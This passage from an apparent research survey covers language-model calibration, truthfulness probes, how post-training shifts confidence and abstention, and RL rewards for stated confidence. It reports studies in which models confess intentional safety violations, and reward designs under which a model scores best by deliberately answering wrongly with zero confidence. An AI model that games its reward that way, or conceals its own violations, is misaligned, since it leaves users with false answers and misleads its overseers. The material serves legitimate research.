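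In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues defined "high confidence" by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so their vector reflects both confidence in an answer and a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the vector's effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure this shift by the same gap, and Gemma abstains exactly when abstention is the most probable option. The experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this direction represents the chance of being right.

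In Gemma, that direction can't represent the chance of being right very well. A probe on the hidden states just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated confidence. When the pushes cut the share of questions Gemma answered from 93% to 33.5%, its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

GPT-4o had a much better signal but used it poorly. By abstaining, it cut its wrong answers by 63% but its correct ones by 53%, which raised selective accuracy from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate calibration questions. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with that AUROC, withholding the same number of answers, starting with the least confident, would have given a selective accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because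 it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. The model's rating of its own answer also had an independent effect on abstention, although it predicted correctness less well than the calibrated confidence did.

### Where probes fail

If hidden states contained a general signal of truth, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores exceeded 0.5, which was nearly guaranteed because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. The probes rarely beat token probabilities on a new dataset, and when they did, the two tasks were mostly similar, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill.

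*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes a different division based on tests of 12 models, in which some of the signal flows from the key words of the question and some comes from the generated answer alone. A probe that relies on one of these sources might well fail where the other matters more.

Some probes do work on kinds of text they were not trained on. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes to find tokens where a small model was uncertain but a larger one was not. The small model's uncertainty there comes from missing knowledge, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of", rather than from having several suitable next words, as after "Sweden has beautiful". Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on computer code, foreign-language text and forum posts, even though Ahdritz and colleagues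 had removed simple cues such as the small model's overall uncertainty and the preceding token. But these probes detect missing knowledge, not wrong answers, and on realistic text they still missed too many cases to be useful.

Errors that come from knowing something are harder to catch. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association would give a correct answer if the question were where he taught law. To find such cases, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated. They then measured how well several signals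 separated each kind of error from correct answers, by AUROC:

| | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Llama-3-8B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, even if the result is false. This fits the Karpathy case, where a familiar name led to a false answer. When Llama was asked about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, 14% of its answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors, which probes detect poorly, therefore made up nearly three in ten of its errors on these subjects.

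The high scores for unassociated errors don't show that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones among equally obscure subjects. Nearly all answers about the least popular subjects were wrong, so popularity alone achieves an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama, without any information from inside the model. The probe's 0.93 may come largely from detecting that a name is obscure.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of confident error, in which the model knows the correct answer but states something false with high certainty. Such errors appeared across models and datasets. Methods that look for uncertainty will mostly miss them. However, *Confidently Wrong* notes that the errors were provoked by altering the prompt, so how often they occur in ordinary use is unclear.

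### Is there a signal to be found?

Gekhman and colleagues think models contain useful knowledge that better methods could bring out. Yona and colleagues argue that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often absent even from the hidden states. As evidence, they cite probes that fail on new data and errors made with high confidence.

The confident errors found by Simhi and colleagues support Yona and colleagues' view less than they appear to. The model had the correct knowledge in those cases, and Simhi and colleagues report that the errors were distinctive enough to single out. Methods based on uncertainty are likely to miss such errors, but a probe might detect them. The associated errors studied by Cheang and colleagues are better evidence for the view, because probes did poorly on them even with direct access to the hidden states. A probe's failure to transfer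 is ambiguous, because it could mean that there is no signal or that there are several.

If a model has never seen a person's birthday, its hidden states can't identify the right one among 365 possible dates. At best, they can mark every date as a guess, and the results on unfamiliar names suggest that models partly do this. Researchers disagree mainly about facts that a model has half learned, or for which it has learned a stronger false association.

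A decisive test would use rare facts of this sort about equally obscure subjects. The model should get a fair share of the answers right by more than luck, and the probe should be trained only on other datasets. An AUROC of about 0.95 on several such tests would be strong evidence of a general signal, and Yona and colleagues estimate that few correct answers would be lost at that level. If many kinds of probe levelled off near the scores of output-based methods, even with more training data and larger models, the signal would probably be missing. Gekhman and colleagues' questions come close to this test, since the models got only about a fifth of them right, but the researchers trained their probe on the same four kinds of fact they tested it on, and measured only how well it ranked answers to the same question.

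A failed search for a signal can't prove that the signal is absent. Researchers could come closer to proof by training a model on invented biographies, because they would then know which facts the model had seen, how often, and next to which misleading details. If a probe failed only on facts the model could not recall under any wording, the result would support Yona and colleagues, whereas failure on facts the model could still recall under another wording would mean the probe was poor.

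## How ordinary post-training changes calibration and abstention

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one. To turn a pretrained network into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example conversations. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that people like. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can grade and training reinforces the successful attempts. All of these stages can change a model's confidence and how readily it abstains, though none is designed to improve calibration.

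### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was worse after training on human preferences.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, and that post-training improved its results on measures of factuality. A model can therefore become more factual while its token probabilities become less accurate estimates of whether its answers are right.

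The usual explanation is that preference training concentrates probability on favoured answers. A simple case shows why rewards can do this. Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers, that the one it prefers is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind, and that the other is right the remaining 30%. Let q be the probability it gives to the preferred answer. Next-token prediction penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true answer, so the expected loss is

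−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The reward even improves the sampled answers, since 70% of them are now right instead of 58%. But the model's confidence has risen to 100%, and no longer matches its success rate.

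Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, has a similar tendency. It uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model with a copy from before this training:

Δ = ln(new probability of preferred reply / old probability) − ln(new probability of rejected reply / old probability)

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Here β is a positive constant, and σ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training pushes to widen the gap between the two replies however wide it already is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this makes models certain even about facts they never learned. They tested prolonged DPO on Mistral-7B with 22,267 factual questions. Errors made with confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight,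 while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

### Why pretrained models are calibrated over meanings

Calibration is harder to measure on open questions than on multiple choice because different wordings of an answer split its probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretrained models are calibrated over meanings as well as tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

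Pretraining doesn't explicitly ask for calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it emerges anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily improve its predictions. Suppose the largest group holds 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every answer in that group until they total 60%, and scale up the others to match. The part of the loss that depends on this split would fall from

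−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments, but have only partial proofs. Since the model writes one token at a time, it can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing its first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when the problem takes a page of working.

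More than 650 experiments largely supported this, covering trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence without reasoning first, and small models did about as well as large ones. When pretrained models reasoned first, they were poorly calibrated on maths, erring towards underconfidence. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up well under 100% of the samples.

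Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find out which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one also trained with DPO. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of four methods. The theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after reward-based training, but it doesn't imply that such training must break calibration.

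The calibration of pretrained models is also less useful for abstention than it sounds. In a simulation that Yona and colleagues designed to match one of Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration plots, abstaining enough to remove most of the errors also removed about half the correct answers.

### A stretched scale or lost information

If post-training only inflates the numbers, developers can correct them afterwards. If it also scrambles their order, a correction can't restore the lost discrimination. A standard correction, temperature scaling, fits one number T on graded questions and replaces each option's probability pᵢ with

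pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

Moon compared models before and after preference training in four open recipes with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Mean confidence minus accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, however, calibration error was within 0.015 of its earlier level in every recipe, and AUROC had moved by at most 0.016, so the damage was almost entirely to the scale of the models' confidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until they adjusted its temperature. In Moon's four recipes, preference training even improved the models' scores under a rule that penalises wrong answers.

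Huang and colleagues' results on closed-book questions look more alarming. They tracked Llama 3.1 8B through each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The table counts answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, measured by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right, share of questions | Confident and wrong, share of questions | Error rate among confident answers |
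|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, from 63 to 852, but confident correct answers almost quadrupled, so the error rate among answers with confidence above 0.95 roughly tripled. This is still a serious failure, because a calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of those answers. Supervised fine-tuning alone doubled the error rate, which suggests that it does more harm than the Mistral comparison implies.

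Huang and colleagues also compared five pretrained models with their chat versions and found that the chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. The exact multiples deserve little weight because two of the paper's tables conflict. One gives Mistral-7B's chat version a lower accuracy than the pretrained model, at 41.6% against 52.3%, while the other shows the chat version ahead on both sets of questions. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the network's weights. But when they removed the special formatting that marks a conversation, confident errors in three chat models fell by 47% to 83%, so the format evidently matters a great deal.

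They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in chat models. At 0.51, sampling is almost useless for deciding when an assistant should abstain, and no rescaling can help. Sampling doesn't always perform this badly after post-training, though. Tao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.817 for sampled agreement with Qwen3-32B, which has also had post-training.

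### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, an assistant should ask for the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain in cases like this, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions may lack necessary details, have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The researchers also made science and maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

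A reply counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out what was missing. A small language model classified the replies, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the tested model abstained.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It also fell on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the questions, but they got more of the answerable problems right.

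Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, also raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Both reasoning models had learned from solutions written by other models, so the 24% drop doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing Tülu 3 after each stage of its training is a more direct test. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most types of question, but abstention on questions with missing details dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. RLVR then reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models learn from rewards for clear-cut answers to give one even when they should abstain, much as they do from right-or-wrong marking.

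In this recipe, preference training made confident errors more common on factual questions, but it also made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. Calibration and abstention can move in opposite directions, so a developer can't infer the change in one by measuring the other.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites a study by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) that also found that reasoning models are worse at abstaining, and adds that these models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

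These results are only indirect evidence about errors of memory. A model can notice that the dog's weight is missing without estimating its own knowledge. A question about a stranger's birthday has no such gap, so the model has to judge whether it knows the answer. The drop in abstention shows that reasoning training can make models too ready to answer, but not that it makes them worse at judging what they know.

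### Better stated confidence, fewer abstentions

Yona and colleagues cite work by Yoon and colleagues (2025) as an encouraging sign that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models. This is compatible with the AbstentionBench results because a model can report low confidence and answer anyway. If 40% of the answers a model gives with 40% confidence are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level even if it never abstains. Training that rewards only correct answers favors answering over abstaining, but it doesn't favor overstating confidence when a user asks for a number.

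Some direct evidence suggests that models express doubt in their reasoning that doesn't reach the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their grader the reasoning text as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. Some of these may be habit, since s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Including the reasoning text also made the grader count more abstentions on questions that didn't call for them. Still, a model can draw on the doubts it has written down when it states its confidence.

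In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how the value of confidence changes as a model reasons. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through ordinary post-training, and trained it further on maths problems in three ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were right. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

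Their confidence measure is high when the model strongly favours one next token. Before any reasoning, they used it to predict which problems the model would solve. Afterwards, they had the model produce many solutions to each problem and tested whether a majority vote became more accurate if only the most confident 10% took part. These are averages over four maths tests:

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
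|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitating solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, so the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident before problems it would fail than before those it would solve. Reversing its scores would give 0.680, so they still carried some information about which problems it would solve. The measure uses only the first token of the reply, so it may partly reflect how fixed the model's opening words had become.

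Once the same model had finished reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four. This fits the finding about stated confidence, since people normally ask for a number after the model has reasoned. The distilled model's confidence, by contrast, was informative early on, but later in the text the model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole response, which lowered calibration error in Ma and colleagues' tests, would therefore favour wrong solutions from this model.

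Li and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model on maths, and some of the differences they found are based on few problems. For example, more than half of the average gain from confident voting after reinforcement learning comes from a 2025 competition set of 30 problems.

Comparable before-and-after tests of the leading models of 2026 are hard to run because their developers rarely release the pretrained versions. In Cacioli's comparison of released models, Claude Opus 4.5 discriminated better than 4.1, so extensive post-training doesn't rule out better discrimination. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell which part of the training caused the improvement.

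### Confessing to misconduct but not to hallucination

If models have doubts they don't express, training them to report their own failings might bring those doubts out. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this. Yona and colleagues write that the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally, however well its developers train it to be honest.

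Other explanations are possible. A model that breaks a rule usually has both the rule and a record of its own actions in the conversation, so it can confess by comparing the two. When a model gives a wrong birthday, nothing in the conversation shows the error. Training on misconduct may therefore teach the model to check its behaviour against its instructions, but not to use any signs of doubt in its hidden states. Preference training may also have made the wrong answer look nearly certain when the model reviews it.

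The probe results reported earlier support a mixed account. Tan and colleagues' classifiers detected many errors that models repeated every time, so the models held some information about those errors even though their answers didn't vary. Cheang and colleagues' probes did much worse on errors that came from a strong false association, so models may hold little information about those errors that they could report.

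Training models on graded answers to confess factual errors would help distinguish these explanations. If the information is missing, confessions on new kinds of questions should be little more accurate than chance. If the model has the information but hasn't learned to use it, its confessions should become about as accurate as a good probe.

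## Training models to state confidence or abstain

Ordinary post-training rewards a model for correct or pleasing answers, but not for indicating which of its answers may be wrong. Developers can train for this directly by fine-tuning the model on examples that state a confidence or say "I don't know". They can also use reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the model's confidence or on whether it abstains.

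Training a model to state confidence or abstain can reduce hallucination by improving discrimination, so that a larger share of the withheld answers are wrong, or merely by moving the threshold, so that the model withholds more answers of every kind. Comparing models that answer the same share of questions helps to tell these effects apart. If one model has higher selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions it answers) at equal coverage, either its answers were more accurate before any were withheld or it is better at choosing which to withhold. If the more accurate model answers fewer questions, the threshold may account for the whole difference.

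### Learning from labelled questions

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on labelled examples to predict a confidence from a question and an answer, with the model's measured accuracy as the target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kapoor and colleagues (2024) trained models to assess their own answers when asked how certain they were, and to refuse when the uncertainty was high. R-Tuning, also from 2024, trains the model to abstain on questions that seem beyond its knowledge.

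Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built their own version of R-Tuning to compare with a newer method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced that question's reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model on all the questions by next-token prediction.

The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without search. It reports right and wrong answers as shares of all questions, and selective accuracy is calculated from those shares. The methods in the last two rows use reinforcement learning.

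| | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 38% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 27% |
| Trained on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 25% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 21% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 37% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 46% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 29% |
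| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 59% |

R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong and right answers by the same proportion, more than a third, so it worked no better than declining questions at random. It improved Qwen's selective accuracy, but Qwen lost more than half of its correct answers. R-Tuning also led models to decline questions they could easily answer. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, one R-Tuned model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83%.

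The labels can become outdated during training because they describe the model as it was when the researchers sampled the 256 answers. The model may become able to answer a question labelled "I don't know", yet still be trained to decline it. It may also forget a fact labelled as known and then be trained to assert something it no longer knows. The labels are also crude, since a single right answer in 256 is enough for a question to count as known.

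Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with reinforcement learning, giving it a bonus for abstaining on questions labelled as unknown to the model. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can do without such labels because it grades the answers the model gives at that moment in its training. Wei and colleagues gave a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples a group of replies to each question and compares them with one another:

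advantage of a reply = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a reply more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it scores above the mean for its group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above the mean and become more common. If the model can answer the question, right answers score higher than abstentions. Under a right-or-wrong reward, wrong answers and abstentions score the same, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those two. Models trained with that reward almost stopped abstaining.

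TruthRL's reward matches the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5, meaning that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of a with Llama on CRAG, one of the four datasets, and supplied retrieved documents with the questions.

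| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76% |

Adjusting the threshold alone greatly changes the error rate here. Going from the first row to the second removes 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. The next step removes 3.6 points of wrong answers but 6.1 points of right ones.

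TruthRL also lowers accuracy compared with the right-or-wrong reward. With retrieved documents, Llama's average share of right answers over the four sets fell from 52.2% to 44.4%, although its share of wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

TruthRL is clearly better than R-Tuning at choosing which answers to withhold. Without search, Llama's coverage was nearly the same with both methods (52% with TruthRL and 53% with R-Tuning), but its selective accuracy was 60% with TruthRL and 37% with R-Tuning. However, as described earlier, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that TruthRL models chose no better than the original models did with semantic entropy. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to act on uncertainty that repeated sampling could already detect, which is still useful because generating one reply takes much less compute than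 generating several.

#### Taking confidence into account

TruthRL treats all wrong answers alike, but *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises a wrong answer more if its tokens had a high average probability. It also bases the reward for abstaining on the model's other replies to the same question. If the model gave six answers, the reward is about 0.44 when five were wrong and about −0.44 when five were right.

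They tested this on questions that came with five Wikipedia passages, so part of the task was to judge whether the passages contained the answer. Selective accuracy was higher than with TruthRL in all six combinations of model and dataset, but for different reasons. Two of the six show this, with coverage and the shares of right and wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

| | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
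|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, TruthRL | 53% | 34% | 19% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, CalibraRL | 39% | 27% | 12% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL | 79% | 60% | 19% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, CalibraRL | 79% | 63% | 15% | 80% |

For Llama on Natural Questions, CalibraRL lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, which looks like the effect of a stricter threshold for answering. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it gave more right answers at the same coverage. A change in threshold can't explain that gain, but better use of the passages could, even if the model's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't improve.

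CalibraRL also lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the answers from 0.35 to 0.24. Starting reinforcement learning from an R-Tuned model instead of the ordinary chat model made the results worse. For Llama, it reduced average selective accuracy from 69% to 60%.

### A reward for honest confidence

A model trained only to answer or abstain has one threshold built in. A model that states a confidence leaves the threshold to the user. Damani and colleagues train for this with a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons, answers, discusses its doubts and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

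reward = y − (q − y)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that one answer. Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's statement affects only (q − p)², which is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. So the best policy is to state the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the figures are:

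| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

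Wu and colleagues reached the same reward from the idea of a threshold. Take the scoring rule under which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and suppose the software shows the answer whenever q is above t. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score is

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2

Twice this is 2qy − q², which equals y − (q − y)² because y is either 0 or 1. So the Brier reward trains the model for all thresholds at once.

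#### What it achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, on HotpotQA and six other tests, including trivia, maths and science.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
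|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

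On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error while losing about one point of accuracy. Its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect answers no better than the token probabilities of the model trained on correctness alone, so only the scale of the scores improved there. On the other tests, RLCR did separate them better, with the highest AUROC of the five (0.68). Its ECE of 0.21 was still poor, and on unfamiliar tests the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 1.

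Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written discussion of doubts. When the RLCR model skipped that discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding a discussion to the model trained on correctness only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a separate run on maths problems, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 52.5% for training with the correctness reward. They suspect that the examples made the model forget some of what it knew.

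Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA, a closed-book test far from its training data, AUROC rose from 0.56 for the original model to 0.70. Accuracy there stayed at about 6%, so wider knowledge can't explain the change.

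Wu and colleagues take this as proof that calibration is a skill models can learn independently of factual knowledge. The ranking did improve, but it is wrong to call this calibration, because the calibration error on SimpleQA was still 0.46. GPT-5 also had a much better AUROC, 0.84, without this training.

### When a wrong answer pays

The balance between the two terms of the Brier reward matters because a model rewarded on the penalty alone could score perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem and tested both sound and unsound ones.

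Suppose the penalty counts double. The best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 gets 0. A penalty based on logarithms creates the same temptation for every p below about 0.65.

These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

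| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty did the most damage on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some of the models' replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is a reasonable way to abstain. But these rewards score an invented answer with a confidence of 0 the same as an honest "Unknown", so they give the model no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

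On two sets of maths problems, the double penalty hardly changed accuracy on BigMath but reduced it on DeepMath from around 40–50% to almost zero.

Tan and colleagues also designed sound rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. Such a shift changes how many answers clear a given confidence threshold, but it doesn't necessarily change how the answers rank by confidence. Although sound, the reward that most favoured underconfidence lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

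### Following a threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues trained a model this way, drawing a new threshold for each question. The model learned to abstain more, but it did so about equally often at every threshold, and it declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

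He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO. In a group of six abstentions and two wrong answers, each abstention scores 0, and each wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also nine times as large at 0.9, so the larger penalty has no effect here. At both thresholds, each abstention gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73.

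The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. A group whose responses all get the same reward provides no training signal. So the threshold can affect the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

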